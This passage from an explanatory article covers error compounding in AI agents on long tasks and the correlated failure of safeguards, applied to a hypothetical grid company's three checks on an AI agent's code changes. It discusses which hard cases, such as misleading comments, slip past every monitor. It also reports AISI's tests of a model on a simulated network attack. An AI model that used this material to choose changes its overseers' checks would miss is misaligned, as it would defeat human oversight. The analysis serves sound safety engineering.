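Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion, as it was with the unknown agent, where only the better runs survive to the second half. Tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the harder tasks have a high constant failure rate and the easier ones a low constant rate, the combined curve will look like a falling rate.

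Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's type of curve can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, and suggests using repeated runs instead. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the long run should carry less risk than the two short ones, because its second hour is safer than its first, and if the rate rises, the long run should carry more.

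When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, the pairs did clearly better for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models in the newer data that allowed the comparison. But when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that METR had timed with people, the result wasn't clear for any of ten models. No version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

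This is a preprint by one author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and it relies on assumptions that METR's data can't check. A task's difficulty might also grow faster than the time a person needs to do it, which would look the same as a rising failure rate. Zhao says testing one task at several lengths would show which is happening. The grid company could do that, and could also run its agent several times on each of its own tasks to see whether the failures are scattered or always occur on the same tasks.

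### Faster or slower than the rule predicts

Sinha and colleagues came closer to this kind of experiment with a task that was difficult only because it was long. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

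Accuracy fell as the task went on, and the researchers tested whether this was due to the task's length or the model's own earlier errors. They replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length alone reduced it. It dropped further as they added more errors. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the record. Larger models lost less accuracy to length but were no less affected by their own errors.

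Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't lower the success rate when any mistake ruins the task. In such tasks, only the damage from length makes errors compound faster than the product rule predicts. Self-conditioning matters in ordinary work, where an agent could notice and fix a mistake, because the first mistake makes another more likely.

Models that reason before answering mostly avoided this problem. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, did 432. If each step were independent and equally likely to fail, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These were all 2025 models working on an artificial task, and the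 researchers warn that success on it isn't enough for long real-world work.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than the product rule predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. The average of all ten models is evidence against the paper's general claim. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, less than the drop to 34% that the same calculation predicts, and then rose slightly on very long tasks. Averaging models of different ability explains some of this, for the same reason that the unknown agent got 53%, but it probably doesn't explain the rise on very long tasks.

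The shortfall probably arises because the longer tasks contain harder steps. The paper attributes it to agents that persist in an error instead of recovering, but the product rule already assumes no recovery, so persistence can't push success below the rule's prediction. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also suggests that the number of steps is a poor guide by itself, since agents that act in physical environments can fail after a few actions while web agents can handle a similar number.

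Errors compound more slowly than the rule predicts when agents correct some of them. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Better models don't necessarily fix a larger share. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three older models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the strongest model's few errors were harder to find. The strongest model still had far fewer errors at the end, having gone from errors on 6% of problems to 5%, while the weakest went from 34% to about 25%.

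*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors don't always compound. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand errors.

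Their system made no errors. It gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. If copies err independently and 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move.

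The weak point was the assumption that errors were independent. Under that assumption, the researchers expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. They saw many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, so the final system discarded both kinds of answer. Even then, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well, because the researchers supplied the strategy and each move has one right answer, so the answers are easy to compare. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped when each vote covered a long chain of additions. The grid agent's work is even harder to divide into such small steps, and no one can give it a correct plan for fixing a bug that nobody has diagnosed.

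### Dangerous abilities follow the same arithmetic

The product rule also applies to tasks that a developer doesn't want its model to be able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI reported about a month later that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10.

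If the steps are equally hard and independent, that means the success rate per step rose from about 96.3% to 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points could be mistaken for noise on a test of separate skills, but here it is enough to double the rate of complete attacks.

The per-step figures are only illustrative. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and each run ended at the first failure, the earlier version should have completed about 18 steps on average. It averaged 22, so some of the later steps were probably much harder than the rest. Ten runs per version is also a small sample. If both versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The improvement is probably still real, because the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 runs, a second simulation that no model had finished before. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as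 Anthropic Claims?* that AISI couldn't determine from the earlier tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

An agent that edits grid software would be useless if it succeeded only 3 times in 10, but an attacker may be able to try again. With three independent attempts, the earlier version would have a 66% chance of completing the attack at least once, and the newer version would have a 94% chance. Those chances would be lower if the attempts tended to fail at the same step.

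## Calculate the risk when one working safeguard is enough

A harmful change gets onto the grid only if all three of the company's checks miss it. Each check misses 1 harmful change in 10, so if the checks are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The agent proposes a harmful change in 1 task in 1,000, so about one task in a million puts a harmful change on the grid. At 10,000 tasks a year, that is 0.01 harmful changes a year, a tenth of the company's limit of 0.1.

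Dung and Mai do the same calculation for ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The grid company would expect 0.01 harmful changes a year if its safeguards fail independently, and 1 a year if their failures are perfectly correlated. Its limit lies between these figures, so whether it meets the limit depends on how often its safeguards fail together.

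### A few hard cases

A *hard case* is one on which most or all safeguards are likely to fail. The two breaker edits in the STPA example were hard cases because neither looked harmful on its own. Suppose that 5% of harmful changes are hard, and that each check misses 90% of these and 5.8% of the rest. Each check's overall miss rate is still 10%. Suppose also that the checks fail independently within each group, so if one check misses a hard case, the others are no more or less likely to miss it.

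| Type of harmful change | Proposed per year | One check misses | All three miss | Go live per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.5 | 5.8% | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 90% | 73% | 0.365 |
| All | 10 | 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |

The company should now expect 0.37 harmful changes a year, or about one every three years. That is 37 times the figure for independent checks and nearly four times the limit. Hard cases come up only once every two years on average, but they make up more than 99% of the harmful changes that go live.

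The second model checks first and misses 10% of all harmful changes. Nearly half of the changes it misses are hard cases, so the fixed rules, which come next, miss 44% of the changes that reach them. The engineer then misses 84% of the remaining changes, over 90% of which are hard. The engineer is as good at the job as before, but the earlier checks have already caught most of the easy changes.

The 5% and the 90% are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If each check still missed 10% overall and 90% of hard cases, the company would meet its limit only if hard cases made up no more than about 1.3% of harmful changes. Hard cases could also make up much more than 5%, particularly if an opponent deliberately chose them.

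### Which improvements lower the risk

Suppose the company has money for one of three projects. It could halve every check's miss rate on easy cases, lower every check's miss rate on hard cases from 90% to 80%, or buy a fourth check similar to the others.

| Improvement | Overall miss rate of each check afterwards | Cut in risk if checks were independent | Actual cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the miss rate on easy cases | 7.3% | 62% | 0.4% |
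| Lower the miss rate on hard cases to 80% | 9.5% | 14% | 30% |
| Add a fourth similar check | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The second project cuts the risk by 30%, while the first cuts it by almost nothing, because easy cases were hardly ever getting past all three checks. But a manager who looks at the overall miss rates would choose the first project. It lowers every check's miss rate by more than a quarter, and the independence formula predicts a 62% cut in risk. The second project lowers the miss rate by only half a percentage point, which a small test could easily fail to detect.

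The fourth check helps little because it misses 90% of the few changes that matter. Each additional check of this kind would remove about another 10% of the remaining risk, and the company would need 16 in all to meet its limit. A single extra check that caught three-quarters of the hard cases would be enough to meet the limit, even if it missed every easy case.

A check that misses more harmful changes can therefore reduce risk more than one that misses fewer. Suppose the company can add either another check like the first three, which misses 10% overall, or a crude one that misses half of all harmful changes, hard and easy alike. The crude check would halve the risk, while the other would cut it by a tenth. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that fail less often.

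The company could also train the agent to propose fewer harmful changes. Halving the number of easy cases would cut the total from 10 a year to about 5, but would reduce the number that go live by only about a quarter of one per cent. Halving the number of hard cases would cut the total only to 9.75, but would halve the number that go live. With fewer easy cases to review, the engineer might read the remaining proposals more carefully. Any further safety benefit from reducing the easy cases would come from that more careful reading, and the company would have to show that it happened.

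This all depends on the easy cases staying easy. If the company neglected them until each check missed 50% of them, about 1.2 a year would go live from that group alone. The company can use the calculation to decide what to improve next, given the checks it already has.

### Why independent work produces dependent failures

The theory behind this example comes from attempts to build very reliable software in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers had long used spare copies of hardware, which work because hardware mostly fails through wear and the copies fail at different times. A spare copy of a program has the same mistakes as the original, as the failure of Ariane 5's standby unit later showed. The proposed solution was to have separate teams write programs to the same specification, without talking to each other, and then take a vote among the programs' outputs. Many people hoped that programs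 written this way would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow, even if the teams really do work independently. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input, some proportion of them would write a program that gets it wrong. Later authors call this proportion the *difficulty* of the input. If it is 30% for some input, two independently written programs both fail on that input 9% of the time. To find how often both fail in use, square the difficulty of each input and average the squares over all the inputs the programs will meet. The average of the squares is always equal to the square of the average plus the variance:

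> chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise it is positive, and two programs fail together more often than the independence formula predicts.

They illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The extra percentage point arises because both coins face the same conditions, even though neither influences the other.

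For any two of the grid company's checks, the average difficulty is 10%, and its square is 1%. Adding the variance of 3.4% gives 4.4%, the share of harmful changes that both checks miss. The result for three checks depends on the average of the *cubes*, which the variance doesn't determine. Suppose 23% of harmful changes were moderately hard, instead of a few being very hard, and each check missed 44% of those and none of the others. Each check would still miss 10% of harmful changes and each pair would still miss 4.4%, but all three would miss only 1.9%, compared with 3.7% before. So a company that has measured every pair of checks could still be wrong by a factor of two about how often all three miss.

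*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two chosen at random both fail 0.37% of the time, while the independence formula gives 0.003%. The second program is still worth having because it removes about a third of the failures, but the formula understates the chance that both fail by a factor of 110.

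The same reasoning applies to machines. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model by Hughes in which two identical pumps stand ready to cool a plant in an emergency, and one is enough. If the first fails to start, that is evidence of stressful conditions, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, conditions are so bad 10% of the time that every such pump fails, and every pump works the rest of the time, so adding a second pump does not reduce the 10% chance of failure.

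Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied voting, where the system fails if most of the programs do. In one hypothetical population, programs failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and about 99% of inputs caused no failures in any program. Five programs voting together cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures predicted a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion required 17 programs instead of the five that formula predicted.

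Voting also works badly on inputs that most programmers get wrong, because adding programs makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee constructed one case in which seven programs were better than any larger number. The grid company might use voting so that a single oversensitive check couldn't block a lot of good work. But if it blocked a change only when two of the three checks rejected it, 97% of hard cases would go live, compared with 90% under one check, and it should expect about 0.58 harmful changes a year. As it added more similar checks to the vote, that figure would settle at about 0.5, because the vote would approve nearly every hard case.

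### Checks that find different things difficult

How hard a change is to check depends on who or what is checking it. A misleading comment makes a change harder for the second model and the engineer to judge, but not for the fixed rules. The rules are likely to miss a new kind of edit that none of them covers, though it might look odd to an engineer straight away.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes:

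> chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B as well. If each input is equally hard for both methods, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. The covariance can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

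Suppose each of the grid company's three checks has its own set of hard cases, each set makes up 5% of harmful changes, and the sets don't overlap. As before, each check misses 90% of its own hard cases and 5.8% of other harmful changes.

| Which cases are hard | One check misses | Two checks miss | All three miss | Go live per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cases for every check | 10% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
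| None (independent checks) | 10% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01 |
| Different cases for each check | 10% | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.006 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 60, though every check has the same score. Most of that gain comes from removing the overlap, since going beyond independence only lowers the risk from 0.01 to 0.006.

Littlewood and colleagues expect the covariance to be positive in practice, but smaller than if both teams had used the same method. If the company's checks were different enough to make the covariance negative, the independence formula would give a cautious estimate. However, the researchers say there seems to be no way to justify assuming this in a real application. They add that even a claim of low correlation needs positive evidence.

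There is still a case for using different methods when each is about equally good. If one working program is enough, and a developer has three equally good methods for five programs, it is better in theory to spread the methods as evenly as possible (two, two and one) than to use one method for three of the programs. Voting systems have no such simple rule. Littlewood and colleagues say one can construct cases in which three programs written by different methods, each with the same failure rate, do worse in a vote than three written by the same method.

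A second method with different weaknesses may still add little if it is unreliable. It could fail on most of the cases that defeat the first method, even though its own worst cases are elsewhere. The grid company would gain little from a keyword filter that missed 95% of bad changes of every kind, however much it differed from the other checks. A new check's value depends on its miss rate on the changes that get past the existing checks.

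These models describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written, but the grid company has three particular checks. For two particular programs, Littlewood and colleagues give a formula of the same form that uses the covariance of the programs' actual failures instead of the covariance of difficulty. The theory therefore gives the company a good reason to expect overlap and a way to calculate its effect, but the company has to measure how much overlap there is.

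### The beta factor

Engineers in the nuclear and process industries, such as oil and chemicals, often use a simpler method that doesn't require them to know how difficult each case is. They divide a component's failures into two kinds. Some affect that component alone, and the rest come from a common cause that disables all the similar components at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of the component's failures that are of the second kind. If each of n identical safeguards fails with probability p, and one working safeguard is enough, then approximately:

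> chance that all fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't contain n, so the risk can't fall below it. Adding more safeguards of the same kind can't lower the first term, because the common cause disables the new ones along with the old.

If the grid company's checks had a beta factor of 0.1, the floor would be 10% of 10%, or 1% of harmful changes. This is roughly equivalent to 1% of harmful changes being hard cases that are certain to pass every check. The table compares how many harmful changes would go live in a year under this assumption and the earlier ones.

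| Number of similar checks | Independent | 5% hard cases | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.17 | 0.100 |

With a beta factor of 0.1, the company is still just over its limit of 0.1 a year whether it uses three checks or ten. To do better, it has to reduce the common cause or add a check that the cause doesn't affect. If the cause were misleading comments, the company could strip comments from the code before the second model reads it, rather than waste money on a third model that also reads them.

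Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues that has some data for beta values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the study's example, a system of three components works if at least two of them do, and it has to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on up to 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but has to fail on less than 0.5% once realistic common causes are included. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience and risk assessments that common-cause failures are a significant reason why safety systems are unavailable.

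With a beta between 0.07 and 0.4, the grid company would expect between 0.08 and 0.4 harmful changes a year, and would meet its limit only near the low end. This range of betas came from hardware, and there is no particular reason to think that checks on an AI agent fall within it. The range is useful mainly as a warning that an assumed beta of 0.01 would need strong evidence.

Using a single number also means assuming that a common cause disables every similar component, so it can't represent a misleading comment that affects the second model and the engineer but not the rules. The NRC's handbook also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which have more parameters. Alpha factors, for instance, give separate probabilities for failures of two components, three components and so on. These models need more data, which is usually scarce because common-cause failures are rare.

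Littlewood warns that beta may change as the components improve. If the work that makes each component more reliable also removes shared faults, beta stays about the same. But if shared faults are different in kind from individual ones, that work may remove only the individual faults, which would raise beta.

The second possibility occurred when the company halved the miss rate on easy cases. In the original example, the three checks behaved as if beta were about 0.36. After the improvement, each check missed fewer changes, but almost as many still got past all three, so beta rose to about 0.50. If the company had measured beta at 0.36 and assumed it would stay there, it would have predicted a 28% cut in risk, when the actual cut was less than 1%.

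Testing can have this effect if it finds the same faults in every component. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. The evidence is mixed on which effect is stronger. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) found opposite trends in two older sets of experimental data. In one, the advantage of three voting programs over a single program tended to grow as the programs got better, and in the other it tended to shrink. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. A company that improves its checks should therefore estimate beta again.

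### Why the same overlap helps in series

The certification firm exida answered a customer's question about a safety system with four final elements (the devices that carry out the safety action, such as valves), all of which had to work. When the customer raised the beta factor, the share of failures attributed to common causes, the system's calculated probability of failure went down. This seemed impossible, because common causes are supposed to make failure more likely.

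The calculation was right because all four elements must work, which makes the system a series arrangement. As with the steps of the agent's tasks, when failures overlap, there are more occasions on which nothing fails. In a redundant arrangement, however, harm occurs only when all the safeguards fail at once.

If two of the grid company's checks are independent, 1% of harmful changes get past both and 19% get past at least one. If the checks share the 5% of hard cases, 4.4% get past both and 15.6% get past at least one. The total number of misses is the same, but more of them fall on the same changes. This raises the company's risk because harm occurs only when both checks miss, though it would lower the risk if a single miss were enough.

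The company's three checks are redundant for stopping harmful changes, since one rejection is enough, but they are in series for letting safe changes through, since all three have to approve. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 2% of safe changes. If these false alarms are independent, the company loses 5.9% of its safe changes, or nearly 600 a year. If all three checks always reject the same safe changes, it loses only 2%, or about 200 a year.

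The company could therefore lose some useful work by making its checks more different from one another. The checks might catch more of the hard cases, but their false alarms would probably overlap less too, so the engineers would have more rejected changes to sort through. If the engineers responded by loosening the checks, they could lose some of the added safety.

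## Measure whether the safeguards fail on the same cases

The grid company can't work out from separate miss rates how often its three checks fail together. It has to run them on the same cases and count the shared failures. The agent proposes only about ten harmful changes a year, too few to learn much from, so the company has to create test cases. Suppose its security staff write 1,000 harmful changes, present them on a copy of the system as if the agent had proposed them, and record which checks let each one through.

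The test has to run every check on every change. In normal operation, the company applies the fixed rules only to changes the second model has accepted, so its ordinary logs don't show whether the rules would have caught the ones the model rejected. The engineer shouldn't know which changes the staff planted or what the other checks decided. Even then, the test may overstate how well the engineer normally catches harmful changes. They normally make up 1 in 1,000 proposals, and someone who keeps finding them during the test will probably start to read more carefully.

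The table shows the average result for 1,000 planted changes under three assumptions.

| Checks that miss the change | Independent checks | 5% hard cases | No hard cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 794 | 836 |
| One | 243 | 148 | 154 |
| Two | 27 | 21 | 9.5 |
| All three | 1 | 37 | 0.2 |

In each of the first two columns, every check misses 100 changes. With hard cases, the number of changes caught by all three checks rises from 729 to 794, but the number missed by all three also rises, from 1 to 37.

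If 37 of the planted changes got through, there would be little doubt that the checks tend to miss the same ones. The company's limit allows the checks together to miss 1 harmful change in 100, or 10 of the planted ones, but a count of 10 wouldn't be enough to show that the company meets the limit. If the true miss rate were exactly at the limit, four or fewer would get through only about 3% of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence that the company is within it.

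### The planted changes must include hard ones

All of this assumes that the planted set contains hard cases in the same proportion as real harmful changes do. The last column shows what happens if the staff write only easy changes. Each check misses about 58, and 0.2 get past all three, as expected for independent checks with that miss rate. The company would conclude that its checks are independent and expect 0.002 harmful changes to get through a year, when the true figure is 0.37. Staff could easily make this mistake, because obvious harmful changes are the easiest to think of. They could also plant too many hard cases. If a fifth of the planted changes were hard, about 146 would get through, four times the true share.

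One remedy is to sort the changes into types and report each type separately. Types might include changes with a misleading comment, or pairs of edits that are harmful only together. Suppose the company plants 500 changes of a type that turns out to be hard to catch, and 500 ordinary ones. It would find that about 73% of the hard type and almost none of the ordinary ones get past all three checks. The overall risk depends on how often the agent proposes the hard type in real work. Planted changes can't show how often that happens, because the staff decided how many of each type to write.

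### Four measures of overlap

The safety claim depends only on how many changes get past all three checks. Researchers use several other measures to see how far two components overlap, and these measures can give quite different impressions. The table applies four of them to any two of the grid checks. With 5% hard cases, about 44 of the 1,000 changes would get past both checks.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for two grid checks |
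|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Joint misses divided by the number that independence predicts | 44 / 10 = 4.4 |
| z-score | The difference between those numbers, divided by its standard deviation under independence | About 11 |
| Error consistency | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be | 0.37 |
| Agreement when both err | Share of joint errors on which both give the same wrong answer | 100% |

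The ratio is the easiest to understand, but its maximum depends on how often the components fail. Two checks that each miss 10% can't have a ratio above 10, even if they always fail together, while two programs that each fail on 0.1% of inputs could reach 1,000. The z-score measures how unlikely the overlap would be by chance, so it grows with the size of the test. With 100,000 planted changes, the ratio would still be 4.4, but the z-score would be over 100.

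Error consistency corrects for the agreement that two good checks would show by chance. If two independent checks each catch 90% of 1,000 harmful changes, they agree on 820, because both catch 810 and both miss 10. The two grid checks agree on 887, which is 67 more than chance. The most they could exceed chance by is 180, so their error consistency is 67/180, or 0.37. A value of 0 means that the checks agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together.

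Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), starts with how often two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigned, then adjusts for chance as error consistency does. For components that can only pass or block, with no probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency. The company could learn more from CAPA than from error consistency about a second model that gives each change a suspicion score.

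Agreement when both err is a useful measure for multiple-choice exams, where each question has several wrong answers. It is useless for the grid checks, because a check can miss a harmful change only by letting it through. Two checks that both miss a change therefore always agree, so the measure is 100% whether they both miss 1 change in 1,000 or 44.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

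The best-known measurement of this kind used human programmers and concerned *N-version programming*, the voting method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed. Some supporters hoped that voting would make up for less testing, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Both ideas depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment designed to test that assumption.

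Twenty-seven students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program was a simple but realistic part of an anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets were different so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

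The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 results per input, and it failed on an input if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post, calculates that independent programs would have done so on about 127. At the significance level the researchers had set, a z-score above 2.33 was enough to reject independence, and the actual score was 100.5.

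The gap is far wider for larger groups of programs. If the 27 programs had failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Three or more actually failed on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. A designer who relies on three safeguards should find this more worrying than the tenfold excess in the overall count.

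Having the same teachers doesn't explain why the students' programs failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be obscure. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. One program with this fault failed 231 times because of it. Another failed only 37 times because the rest of its code was different, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

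Another shared fault caused much less overlap. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Counting joint failures is therefore necessary even when the shared faults are known.

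Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Another possibility was that compilers and testing catch one person's slips more easily than a misconception that many people share, so the shared faults remain.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They wrote that it measured a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were far too few, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that their own experiments had given different results.

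Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had tested their own programs. The students' programs had also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one UCLA experiment, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and groups of three failed on 20%, although the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

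Their best reply was that the UCLA team, whose experiment supposedly contradicted theirs, had counted identical faults but apparently had not tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. The UCLA team reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs. But in the 1986 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the code, could still cause programs to fail on the same input. A later team led by NASA did collect data on joint failures, from 20 programs written at four universities. That team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

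The critics could still be right that stricter methods reduce the overlap, since nobody had run a controlled comparison when Knight and Leveson replied. But anyone who multiplies failure rates together needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the critics hadn't produced any. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than the attacks implied. They tested one small problem, said the result might not extend to others, and never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work. They advised against using it in crucial systems for the time being if the reliability analysis had assumed independence.

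### The same experiment with coding agents

A second or third version of a program used to cost about as much as the first, but AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the experiment from the original specification. They used 23 models through five agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. When run on a million inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

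At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. The ratio for the students was about 10, but the lower figure here is weak evidence of progress. The worst program failed so often that chance overlaps with it make up about three-quarters of the expected number, which pulls the ratio down. The ratio was 17.5 for the Python programs alone and 155 for the Pascal programs alone.

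Nearly all the joint failures seem to come from one group of programs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, and two others failing together on ten more. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can hold them, so the programs gave the wrong answer.

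Using different suppliers didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of failing programs from different agent products, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same product. None of the Codex programs failed, so choosing Codex would have helped a great deal. But all 48 programs had passed the 200-test screening, so the results gave no basis for choosing it.

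This was again a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so a second run would probably change the exact counts. Still, the result is evidence that a different vendor and a different programming language are not enough to make failures independent.

### Gains without independence

Voting can still improve reliability when programs don't fail independently. For both experiments, researchers calculated how often each possible group of three programs would fail if it decided by majority vote.

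| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Improvement from voting | 19 times | 3 times |
| Improvement if failures were independent | About 650 times | About 1,300 times |

The students' programs gained more from voting, even though their observed-to-expected ratio was higher. That ratio depends on how many inputs cause at least two programs to fail, not on how many programs fail on each. On the worst inputs in 1986, eight of the 27 programs failed. In 2026, about 18 of the 48 failed on nearly every input where more than one program failed.

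Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Groups of three programs did better on average than single programs, but their results were close to all or nothing. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and almost all the other groups failed on all 419 shared inputs. Voting did not remove errors that two of the three members shared, but it did remove errors that only one member made, so even a group that included the worst program failed at most 419 times.

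A designer could instead treat any disagreement as a warning. Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. If the 2026 programs worked this way in groups of three, only groups drawn entirely from the 18 would miss the 419 inputs. That is about 5% of groups, compared with 31% under majority voting. The grid checks follow a similar rule, since one rejection stops a change.

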